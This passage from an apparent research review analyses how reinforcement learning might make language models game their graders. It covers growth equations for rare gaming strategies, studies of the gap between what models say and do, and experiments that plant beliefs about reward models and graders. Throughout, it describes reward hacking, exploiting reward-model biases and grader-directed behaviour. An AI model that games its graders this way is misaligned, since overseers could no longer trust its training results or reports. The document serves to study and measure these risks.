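The estimate of 200 time units is too low for groups of ordinary size. The equation assumes groups large enough to reflect the true share of gaming, but when p is 0.01%, a group of sixteen will usually contain no gaming rollout. The bonus for standing out cannot exceed 3.9, and once it reaches that limit, growth again depends on p². Allowing for this raises the time to about 2,600 units, which is about four times faster than plain gradient ascent but hundreds of times slower than replicator dynamics.

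The adjustment also doesn't help much on a task that honest work often passes. In the earlier example, honest work passed on 40% of rollouts, so rewards vary a good deal even if the model never games. Dividing by their spread roughly doubles the speed but doesn't remove the p². The adjustment boosts rare gaming most on tasks that honest work almost never passes.

#### Penalties for moving away from an earlier policy

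Rad and colleagues also considered updates that maximise reward minus a penalty for distance from the model's current policy. With small steps, these updates follow replicator dynamics, so an algorithm that solved this maximisation problem exactly at each step would remove most of the disadvantage of rarity. Practical algorithms usually take a few gradient steps on sampled rollouts and cap the size of each change. Rad and colleagues calculate that the cap does not affect the main growth term when steps are small.

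A penalty for distance from the *starting* policy has nearly the opposite effect, because it puts a ceiling on gaming. If the penalty is b times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the logit moves in proportion to

p(1 − p) [D − b(x − x₀)]

where x₀ is the starting logit. Growth stops when x has risen by D/b. With D = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the odds of gaming can rise by a factor of about 148 and no more. Gaming that starts at 1% could then reach about 60%, but gaming that starts at 0.01% would stop at about 1.5%, no matter how long training continued. This is the one case among the simple rules where rarity changes the outcome as well as the delay. The ceiling disappears if developers leave the penalty out, as Rad and colleagues did in their own experiments.

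#### Chance

These equations describe average behaviour. Real updates depend on which rollouts the model happens to sample, and Rad and colleagues compare the resulting fluctuations to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a finite population. The fluctuations shrink as the groups get larger. If a strategy has a starting rate of 0.01%, only about one in 625 groups of sixteen rollouts contains an attempt, so chance matters early in training. A strategy whose probability is exactly zero never grows under these rules, because there is nothing to reinforce.

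### When the guess is unreliable

The calculations so far hold D fixed. For gaming, D depends on q, the reliability of the model's guesses. Suppose that a right guess gains g compared with honest work, a wrong one loses l, and every attempt costs c, perhaps because the extra reasoning uses up a limited number of words. Then

D = q g − (1 − q) l − c

This is positive, so that training reinforces gaming, only if

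q > (l + c) / (g + l)

With g = 0.2, l = 0.1 and c = 0.02, the break-even point is 0.12/0.3, or 40%. At a reliability of 90%, D is 0.15. At 50% it is 0.03, so gaming still grows, but a fifth as fast. At 20% it is −0.06, so training makes gaming rarer.

The penalty for attempting a guess matters more when right and wrong guesses change the reward only slightly. If a right guess gained 0.02 and a wrong one lost 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 per attempt would put the break-even point at 100%, so even perfect guessing would bring no advantage. With no penalty, the break-even point would be about 33%. A skeptic who argues that models guess too unreliably to benefit therefore has to know how much right and wrong guesses gain or lose on the tasks in question, as well as how often models guess right.

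Low p therefore slows the strategy's growth, and low q turns growth into decline. Their interaction partly supports the occasional-integration reply, because under plain gradient ascent the factor p² slows decline as much as growth. A losing strategy at 0.01% takes about 10,000 units of time to fall by half, where a unit is now 1/(k|D|), compared with 0.7 under replicator dynamics. A model can therefore keep making bad guesses at a very low rate for most of a run. If it meanwhile learns more about its graders from other tasks, D can turn positive before training has removed the strategy.

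If a model starts out gaming on 60% of rollouts with the same poor guesses, training lowers p quickly while gaming is common, then more and more slowly. If the guesses improve after p has fallen to 1%, p rises as slowly as it would in a model that started at 1%. In this respect, frequent, unreliable gaming early in a run could be worse for the reply than rare gaming, unless the practice improves the guesses quickly enough to keep p from falling.

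Rad and colleagues tested the distinction between speed and direction with an unreliable grader instead of an unreliable guesser. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the grader's verdicts. They measured the grader's quality by J, the share of correct solutions it rewards minus the share of incorrect solutions it rewards. J enters the growth equation exactly as D does, because both are differences in average reward between two kinds of answer.

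Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs for each setting were as follows.

| J | Correct solutions rewarded | Incorrect solutions rewarded | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
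| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The results clearly show the change of direction at zero. They give weaker support to the theory's other prediction, that a noisy but informative grader leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one. The noisy settings were still well behind when the runs ended, which is consistent with slower progress towards the same accuracy but does not establish it.

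The equations also fail to explain the collapse at J = −0.1, where a slightly misleading grader harmed the model more than a perfect grader helped it. Rad and colleagues suggest that declining models wrote longer answers, which hit a length limit and received no reward even when correct. This would mean that training changed D itself in the growth equation.

### Gaming that earns no more than honest work

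Some gaming attempts have no advantage over honest success, such as reasoning that the hidden tests are thorough and then repairing the meeting-time function properly. A simple mathematical model that Geodesic published in 2026 predicts that even then, training will increase the share of whichever is already more common, such gaming or honest success.

In Geodesic's model a policy chooses among three actions, each with its own logit. Two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. Under plain gradient ascent, each logit moves at a speed equal to the probability of the action times its advantage. The two good actions have the same advantage, so the one with the higher probability gets the larger push. For two equally good actions with probabilities w₁ and w₂,

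d/dt ln(w₁/w₂) = k (w₁ − w₂) × (their advantage)

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the first action is ahead and the third still occurs. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for any number of strategies. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio would not change.

Suppose that a model initially repairs the function honestly on 40% of rollouts, produces an equally good repair by gaming on 1%, and fails on 59%. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, gaming has dropped to about 0.2%, even though every gaming rollout earned full reward. Under replicator dynamics, gaming would have risen to about 2.4%.

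The occasional-integration reply therefore holds only if, on at least some tasks, gaming earns strictly more than the best honest practice available. Because failures lower the model's average score, a rare gaming attempt can score far above that average and still become less common relative to honest successes that score just as well. Conversely, if reasoning about the grader is already the more common route to success when reinforcement learning begins, the same mechanism favours it without any extra reward.

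Geodesic extends the model to motives that the grader cannot see. One pattern of thought usually fails, while two others, one aligned and one misaligned, do equally well in training but lead to different behavior elsewhere. The simulated training curves look identical regardless of the initial balance between these two, but only the run that starts with mostly aligned thinking still leads to good behavior outside training.

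#### A hack that always works

Geodesic also considers a model that can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully and has a hack that works on all of them. Faithful work receives an average reward of 0.8, and the hack receives 1. If the two start out equally common, the model learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model first learns faithful work, because its being more common at the start outweighs its slightly lower reward. Even once faithful work is nearly universal, the hack's reward is still 0.2 higher, so with enough further training the hack replaces it.

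A rare but better strategy could take a very long time to win. With D = 0.2, the basic calculation puts the climb from 0.01% to 50% at about 50,000 units of 1/k, five times as long as with D = 1. The calculation assumes that faithful work stays at 80%, although practice could improve it and erode the hack's advantage. Geodesic's result supports the reply's claim that such a strategy eventually wins, but a developer who stops training during the faithful phase would not see this happen.

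Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. Geodesic simulated updates from finite groups of rollouts, starting many runs from the same policy. With small groups and large steps, the runs ended with very different policies. When the two best actions had equal rewards and equal starting rates, chance in the first few steps determined which one dominated. When the hack earned more reward but was initially rare, some runs found it early, even from starting points where the averaged equations predicted that the model would still be working faithfully at the end. A low starting rate therefore protects any single run less than the averaged equations suggest.

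Geodesic stresses that these simulations are aids to intuition and don't show that language models behave the same way. The simulations have three options and a single task, and their results depend on how logits turn into probabilities. A language model spreads its strategies over many words and uses the same network for every task, so a success on one task can change what it does on another. A rare strategy that is useful on almost every task might gain a lot from this.

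### Many tasks at once

*Physics of RL* studies that possibility with a model of a policy that trains on many tasks in parallel. On each task, the policy either reasons about reward, with probability p, or doesn't. Its average reward is

p s + (1 − p) h

where s is the average reward when it reasons about reward and h is the average reward when it does not. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and h the local skill, since h may consist of habits that help on one task only. The difference s − h plays the part of D, but here both skills can improve.

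Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, and at a rate that the post calls its learnability. If p, s and h each have their own logit and all three follow the gradient of the average reward, then on a single task

- the logit of p rises at the speed p(1 − p)(s − h);
- the logit of s rises at the speed a p s(1 − s);
- the logit of h rises at the speed b (1 − p) h(1 − h).

The numbers a and b are the learnabilities, measured relative to how fast p can change. When p is small, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill. On a single task, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start at a higher skill level, if the local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or it can start with no advantage but improve so quickly from its few attempts that it pulls ahead.

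#### Critical diversity

With several tasks, reinforcement on one also changes the logits of the others, and the strength of this transfer can differ between reasoning about reward and each skill. The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins. When reasoning about reward transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, critical diversity rises as the starting rate falls, roughly linearly on a log-log plot.

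To see where the line comes from, suppose that reward-seeking succeeds on 90% of attempts throughout, while the local skill starts at 40% and has a learnability of 1. Reward-seeking's advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0 as the local skill catches up, and totals about 2.5 units on one task. Gaming needs 108 units to get from 1% to 50% in the basic calculation, so a single task provides only about 2% of what it needs. If the advantage from every task carries over fully to all the others and the local skills do not carry over at all, about 43 tasks would be enough.

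The same calculation for other starting rates, and for a version in which p and h follow replicator dynamics, gives these approximate critical numbers of tasks:

| Starting rate | Plain gradient ascent | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 405 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 17 |

Under plain gradient ascent, a strategy with a tenfold lower starting rate requires roughly ten times as many tasks, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Under replicator dynamics, it requires only four or five more tasks. The line in *Physics of RL* therefore depends on how heavily the update rule penalises rarity and is not a general law about variety in training.

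Task variety helps gaming in this example because each new task reinforces the same general habit, while honest skill starts again at 40%. If a developer divided a fixed number of rollouts among more tasks, gaming would grow no faster per rollout, but honest skill on each task would improve more slowly, so gaming would keep its advantage for longer.

This result depends on reasoning about reward transferring between tasks better than honest skill does. If only a tenth of the effect of each reinforcement carried over to other tasks, a strategy with a starting rate of 1% would need about 420 tasks instead of 43. If honest skill transferred equally well, a greater variety of tasks would favor neither. Someone who has learned to find the fault in a function that converts meeting times will also be better at finding one in a function that rounds prices, so skill on coding tasks surely transfers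 more than the example assumes. The argument that a model will learn to game its training is stronger when the tasks require quite different skills but their graders have similar weaknesses.

The post also reports simulations in which tasks differ. They place each task at a point in an abstract space, make transfer weaker between more distant tasks, and draw starting rates, skills and learnabilities at random. Critical diversity again rose as the starting rate fell, with similar slopes for three arrangements of the tasks. The simulations assume that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. They also rescale each arrangement to give comparable results at one starting rate, so only the slopes are informative, not the actual numbers of tasks.

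#### Objections to the model

*Physics of RL* acknowledges several unrealistic assumptions. It sorts every rollout into one of two kinds, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up transfer from different tasks as if the contributions never interfered. It also assumes that getting better at the task without thinking about reward does not improve the reward-seeking skill. But a model that guesses what the hidden tests contain still has to write code that passes them, so most of what it learned from honest practice would help. The post notes that accounting for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach, because honest practice would no longer close the gap between the two kinds of rollout by itself.

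One commenter draws a different conclusion from the same dependence, arguing that training should favour improving local skill directly if reward-seeking only adds a layer of reasoning on top of it and that layer carries a penalty. The commenter adds that a penalty could also help reward-seeking, because one general skill might incur less of it than a separate skill for every task. The model cannot settle this because it has no penalty term, but the break-even formula shows what one would do. If gaming always draws on the full honest skill, its advantage is whatever the guess about the grader adds, minus the penalty for making it. Gaming would then lose at any level of diversity if the guess added 0.01 and carried a penalty of 0.02.

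Another objection is that nothing in the equations is about reward. They describe any general skill that competes with narrow ones. A commenter gives the example of arithmetic, which generalises well without being reward-seeking, and careful reading of the task and checking one's own work would also fit. This seriously limits what the model can support. Variety may favour general ways of thinking, but reasoning about the grader has to compete both with narrow habits and with honest general ways of thinking, which probably start out far more common.

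It is also unclear which skill is easier to learn. One commenter suggests that thinking explicitly about reward might lead a model to try better strategies and carry what it learns from one task to the next, but finds it quite plausible that motives tied to a particular context would do better because they bring the most effective strategies for that context to mind. In the equations, the question is whether a is larger than b, and there is no theoretical reason to expect the same answer for every kind of task.

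*Physics of RL* proposes to measure these quantities in small experiments, because too many things change at once in a full training run. Researchers would finetune a model to reason about reward at a chosen rate and with a known advantage, then train it on each task separately and on progressively larger sets of tasks. If the mathematical model is right, the minimum starting rate at which gaming wins should fall as the sets grow.

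## Studies of the gap between what models know and what they do

Gaming that starts out very rare can take a long time to become common. Skeptics expect it to start that way because language models often fail to act on what they know. Most of the evidence for this failure comes from studies that ask a model about its values, preferences or knowledge and then compare its answers with its choices.

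### Stated values and actual choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, two language models wrote actions expressing ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers used these actions to create 15,000 questions, each offering a choice of four, and gave them to ten leading models. The models also rated how closely 40 short descriptions of people's values matched their own. The correlation between how strongly a model endorsed each value and how often it chose the matching action averaged 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. For 47 human participants, it was 0.41.

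Ignorance doesn't explain the weak link between the models' stated values and their choices. When asked which action best expressed a given value, four of the models answered correctly 88.7% of the time. However, a correlation over ten values is imprecise, and testing ten models adds little because their choices were nearly identical. People also show much the same gap, yet they can work out what an examiner wants, so a skeptic should be cautious about inferring from the gap that models can't.

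*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) measured the gap for a single value, altruism. Each of 24 models rated itself on 15 statements and made 17 forced choices three times each, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The self-ratings averaged 77.5%, but the models chose the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time. The average gap was about 12 points, but it varied widely between models. One model's self-rating was 33 points above its behaviour, and another's was 17 points below. The two percentages also measure different things. The self-rating is a position on a seven-point scale, so a model that rates itself 5.65 out of 7 has not predicted that it will choose altruistically 77.5% of the time.

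Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided this problem by pairing questions whose answers correspond exactly. One question asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The other asks the model, as a summer camp counsellor, to choose between an individual obstacle race and a team challenge. There are 1,225 such pairs, and random answers would agree on half of them. GPT-4 Turbo's answers agreed on 76%, and those of the other 11 models on between 49% and 73%. Prompting GPT-4 to state the belief behind its choice before choosing raised its score only to 79%, and two smaller models did slightly worse with it. These models are now several generations old.

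A possible objection is that questionnaires designed for people do not suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) addresses this with 300 new statements about habits that models actually have, such as agreeing too readily or refusing too often. The models' descriptions of themselves still matched their behaviour only on verbosity.

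### Preferences and the quality of work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested something closer to strategic misbehaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues worry that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. They argue that a model cannot strategically pursue a misaligned goal unless its preferences influence its behaviour. They therefore ranked five leading models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then checked whether those preferences affected the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

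| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | Rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients; rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear relation in two; differences below one percentage point |
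| Completing tasks with several steps and tools to benefit a recipient | No significant effect in any model |

The precondition therefore holds for advice but barely, if at all, for the quality of work. The result for multi-step tasks is only weak evidence that there is no effect, because Slama and colleagues had the resources to test only ten recipients per model and acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum to measure automatic responses. This limits what the study can show about training gaming, which depends on reasoning. In the summary on the institute's website, they note that they did not directly measure sandbagging.

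A later experiment produced a more convincing null result. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical incident reports. They told the model in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won a competition. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the piece written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

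The models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort to the prompt, the resulting piece won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising to fund something harmful reduced the win rate to 40.5%. The rankings were also coherent, predicting about 94% of held-out choices. Of these studies, this one helps the skeptic most, because a measurable preference did not motivate the models to do better work, even though other prompts readily improved it.

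### What an average says about the integration rate

None of these figures is an integration rate. Suppose a model chooses altruistically 77.5% of the time when it draws on its description of itself, and at some other rate when it acts from habit. Each row below would produce Andric's average of 65.6%.

| Share of choices that draw on the self-description | Altruistic choices when acting from habit |
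|---|---|
| 80% | 18% |
| 1% | 65.5% |
| 0% | 65.6% |

A gap of 12 points could therefore arise whether a model uses its self-knowledge on most attempts, a few or none. Even a gap of zero would not show that the model uses it, because a model that happened to act altruistically 77.5% of the time out of habit would match its self-description without ever consulting it.

A weak correlation is just as ambiguous. The correlation of 0.32 could arise if a model used its stated values on every question about advice but gave more weight to what would work in the situation, or if it used them on one question in a hundred. It could also arise if the model never used them, because the same training text could have shaped both its questionnaire answers and its advice.

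A strong correlation does not imply frequent use either, because averaging over thousands of questions makes a tiny effect show up as a strong correlation. For one of the five models that Slama and colleagues tested, the correlation between preference for a recipient and accuracy on the reading questions was 0.64. But accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The preference might have decided the answer to one question in 150 and had no effect on the rest, or it might have slightly affected every answer.

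The null result from Zhou and Ackerman allows a better estimate of the rate, but it doesn't rule out occasional use. Suppose the favoured outcome motivated a model as much as the direct appeal did on some share of attempts, and had no effect on the rest. Each percentage point of such attempts would raise the win rate by about 0.27 points. The observed 51.2% would then correspond to a share of about 4%, and the upper end of the confidence interval to about 13%. If the favoured outcome had a weaker effect than the appeal, the share could be higher. Reinforcement can work on behaviour that occurs at rates far below these.

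#### Averages over different contexts

An average over many contexts is also a poor guide to how often a model uses its knowledge in the contexts where doing so raises its reward. Suppose training covers 100 equally common kinds of task. The model tries gaming on 30% of attempts at one kind, where the hidden tests are easy to guess, and never on the others, so its average rate is 0.3%. Under plain gradient ascent, the rate on that one kind of task would reach 50% after about 4 units of training on it, compared with about 344 if it had started at 0.3%.

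When the contexts where gaming would benefit the model are common, the average limits how high the rate in those contexts can be. If they made up half of all attempts, an average of 0.3% would mean a rate of at most 0.6% in them. The rate in them could also be lower than the average, so the ambiguity does not always support the reply.

How closely models' behaviour matches their stated intentions varies by task and by model. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions and then tested the matching behaviour in the same conversation. The average correlation was 0.25, but it was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking in a card game. For implicit bias it was −0.59, meaning that models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers.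 When the researchers moved the questions and the behavioural tests into separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only to 0.53, while the one for sycophancy disappeared. Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a positive link. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in economic games, the gap's effect on a partner's payoff also depends on the game and the model.

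### Finished models and further training

Most of these studies measure values, preferences or general habits, and a model may have little reason to act on those. Andric's test, for example, did not reward models for being as altruistic as they rated themselves. A correct guess about a grader, by contrast, can earn reward. The studies also mostly measure finished models, so they don't test the inertness argument's prediction about further training.

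Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied both this gap and the effect of reinforcement. They gave Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, a game with several buttons that paid out different average amounts. The prompt told the model to calculate a score for each button that combined its past payouts with how little the model had tried it, then press the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when it did, it often pressed the best button among those it had already tried (58%) instead of the one with the highest score (21%).

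This gap is severe, and unlike a correlation, it is close to a rate of use per attempt. If models acted on self-knowledge in even a small fraction as many attempts as they acted on these calculations, p would be well above the rates that worry proponents of the reply.

The researchers then trained two smaller versions of Gemma 2 on the same kind of game for 30,000 updates, using the payouts as the reward. Both versions came closer to the best possible play. The smaller of the two tried fewer buttons after 10,000 updates than before training, but more after 20,000 and 30,000, so stopping at 10,000 would have made training appear to worsen the problem. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27B model, which they did not train. The trained models still explored too little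 unless they received extra reward for trying new buttons, which fits the skeptic's point that training cannot reinforce what a model never tries.

### Knowledge that training seldom shows in use

A skeptic can reply that self-knowledge should be harder to use than values. Training text is full of people acting on their values, but it seldom shows a language model using facts about its own training to complete a task. A model could therefore learn to recite those facts without learning to apply them.

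The best support for this comes from Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*. They trained networks from scratch on invented codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with their coded forms. The training data contained complete definitions of the codebooks and exercises in encoding messages, but for some codebooks the exercises left out certain pairs. The trained networks could reproduce the definitions, and could encode messages with the unpractised pairs when a definition was in their context. Without it, their performance on those pairs was close to zero. In a related failure, agents trained by reinforcement learning to find objects in mazes were much worse at finding objects that they had often passed but never had to look for.

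Leading language models can also neglect useful information from earlier tasks. *LatentGym* (2026) reports that, in a number-guessing game where the answer always came from the same three values, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly began later rounds with a general search instead of trying the earlier answers. Similar failures sometimes occurred even when the prompt said there was a pattern. A model that behaved this way in training might not notice that hidden tests kept checking the same days.

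But Lampinen and colleagues also found conditions under which networks do use such knowledge. Retrieving the relevant definition and adding it to the network's input solved the codebook problem, and strong associations in the training data helped on other tests. A reasoning model can do some of this retrieval itself by writing down what it knows, whereas the networks in the codebook experiment had no chance to write out a definition before encoding a message. A mention of hidden tests may be enough to prompt a reasoning model to consider what they cover. If so, it would use its self-knowledge mostly on tasks that hint at a grader.

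Examples of knowledge in use also help models act on what they know. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, training a small model on its beliefs together with situations that showed them in action raised the agreement between what it said and what it did to 86%, compared with 71% when the training repeated the same questions without those situations. Two other models improved by 7 and 10 points. Reinforcement could provide similar examples of self-knowledge in use, in the form of successful gaming rollouts, but only after the model had produced some of its own.

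The codebook results suggest a limit to how far a model would generalise from those examples. The networks had practised encoding with most of the pairs in a codebook, but this did not teach them to use the remaining pairs. By analogy, rewarding a model's guess that hidden tests cover the clock changes might make that guess more common without making the model more likely to use what it knows about reward models or human graders. Testing whether a model that can write out its reasoning has the same limitation requires experiments on beliefs about graders themselves.

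## Experiments that plant beliefs about the grader

Researchers can test whether a language model acts on something it has only read by training it on invented documents and then giving it a task that never mentions them. An early experiment planted facts about imaginary chatbots, and later ones planted facts about graders. Models do act on such facts, but how often depends heavily on their other training.

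### Facts about imaginary chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots with peculiar habits. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the habits, then asked it in English how Pangolin would respond to a question about the weather. The prompt didn't mention German, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

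After training on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise in the scoring. With 300 different paraphrases instead of copies, accuracy rose to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but acting on them was much harder. When the researchers added worked examples for three other chatbots, GPT-3's accuracy averaged 37%. It almost always succeeded at repeating a set phrase but almost never at answering in German.

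Berglund and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to use this kind of knowledge. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on the descriptions and then rewarded it for one-sentence film reviews written as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and another 10 points if it was in German. They trained a control model the same way, but without the descriptions of Pangolin. After 500 updates, the model that had been trained on those descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time (± 1.6 points) and earned an average reward of 9.16 (± 0.17). The control model never found the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95. These figures are averages over 50 runs.

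This supports the occasional-integration reply in one respect, because a fact from documents led the model to try a behavior it would otherwise not have tried, and reinforcement then made that behavior common. But the model had no belief about a grader. It had learned what Pangolin does, and the researchers had arranged for that behavior to earn a reward about ten times larger than any other available.

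The initial rate of German is also unclear. In a related test with a different prompt, LLaMA-7B answered as Pangolin in German 9% of the time. In the reinforcement learning experiment, a chatbot that the documents described as Spanish-speaking initially used Spanish in 0.01% of its replies. The experiment would be a striking case of growth from a very low rate if German began near 0.01%, but it would provide little evidence about rare strategies if German began near 9%.

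The researchers never trained the model on prompts that named the Spanish-speaking chatbot, and by the end its use of Spanish had risen to only 0.15%. This suggests that reinforcement made German common but did little to strengthen the general practice of following a description. Similarly, in the codebook experiment, practice with some symbols did not teach the network to use the others.

### Facts about reward models

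Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted beliefs about the grader by training a model on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases, and it exploited the remaining five as well.

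Knowledge and training could each have contributed to this result. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, separated the two by repeating the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. After training the model on the documents, they collected examples of it exploiting the biases. They told the model in its instructions that its goal was to maximise a reward model's score, and began its answer with a plan to exploit the relevant biases. They also collected answers without this prompting. They scored every answer by the number of biases it used, removed the planning, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. As far as their filter could detect, none of this training data gave the model a chance to use the five held-out biases.

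The preference training raised the model's use of the held-out biases well above the level that the documents alone had produced. Training the model simply to imitate the high-scoring answers lowered it below that level. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some answers that could have used a held-out bias but didn't. Imitating those answers would teach the model to leave the bias out, whereas comparing good answers with bad ones would still teach it to exploit biases in general.

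The documents were necessary, because the model was very unlikely to guess the five held-out biases without them, but most of the effect came from practice with the other 46. The researchers also prompted the model to connect what it had read with what it was writing. A skeptic can fairly object that ordinary training includes no such prompt.

The later results favour the reply. Rewarding the model for using some facts about a grader made it more likely to use others, which had hardly happened with Pangolin. A plausible explanation is that the rewarded behaviours were more varied. Putting chocolate in recipes and adding unnecessary decimal places have little in common except that the reward model supposedly likes them, whereas Pangolin's reviews could earn the bonus through a single habit. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature inside the network that was active both when the model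 exploited various biases and when it read the documents describing them. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, although the feature also responds to chemistry terms.

The general tendency was still weak in Llama. When a news article in the prompt revealed a new preference, the trained model followed that preference only slightly more often if the article attributed it to a reward model than if the article attributed it to, say, a mathematician. In a version of the experiment based on Anthropic's Haiku model, training widened that difference by 11 percentage points.

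### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that reads that graders like a certain style may adopt it for reasons other than pleasing the grader. The documents may have brought the style to mind, or the model may have inferred that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues encountered the second problem in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European regulation on coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply and changed its code accordingly.

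They solved this by setting the grader against a rival. Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, works as follows:

1. Choose two styles that are equally correct. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
2. Write documents set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and train one copy of the model on them.
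3. Write matching documents for a world where the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions, and train a second copy on those.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any of this, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, define the grader gap as

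grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't)

Suppose that a model uses comprehensions 60% of the time out of habit. The rates below are invented.

| What the model does | Grader wants comprehensions | Users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows its habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |
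| Follows the grader on 30% of attempts, otherwise its habit | 72% | 42% | +30 points |
| Follows users on 30% of attempts, otherwise its habit | 42% | 72% | −30 points |
| Follows the grader on 30% and users on 30%, otherwise its habit | 54% | 54% | 0 |

If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would not change. Imitation can't explain a gap either, because the documents describe what each party likes but never show a model acting on it. The last row shows that the measure can miss a model that often acts on its beliefs about the grader, because the gap is zero if the model follows the rival's preferences equally often.

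The full experiment used three pairs of styles: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The grader's three rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which was a control that the researchers expected to matter little to a model writing code. For averages across styles, they calculated the gap in logits instead of percentage points, because a model that already uses double quotes 98% of the time has little room to use them more. In the table's second row, rates of 72% and 42% give a gap of about 1.27 logits.

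To check that the gap reflects what a model cares about, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version's gaps slightly favoured the grader, but less than the original model's had, so the measure still detected the direction of the training.

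### Changes during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an OpenAI reinforcement learning run that developed the capabilities of o3. This run, in which metagaming became more frequent, included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style, pair of parties and direction, then tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted for this measurement.

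Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour against every rival grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that each gap grew, first for all attempts and then only for those in which the model's written reasoning correctly recalled a planted preference.

| Pair | All attempts | Attempts with correct recall |
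|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| Users and European law | 0.980 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI's leadership and European law | 0.835 | 0.598 |

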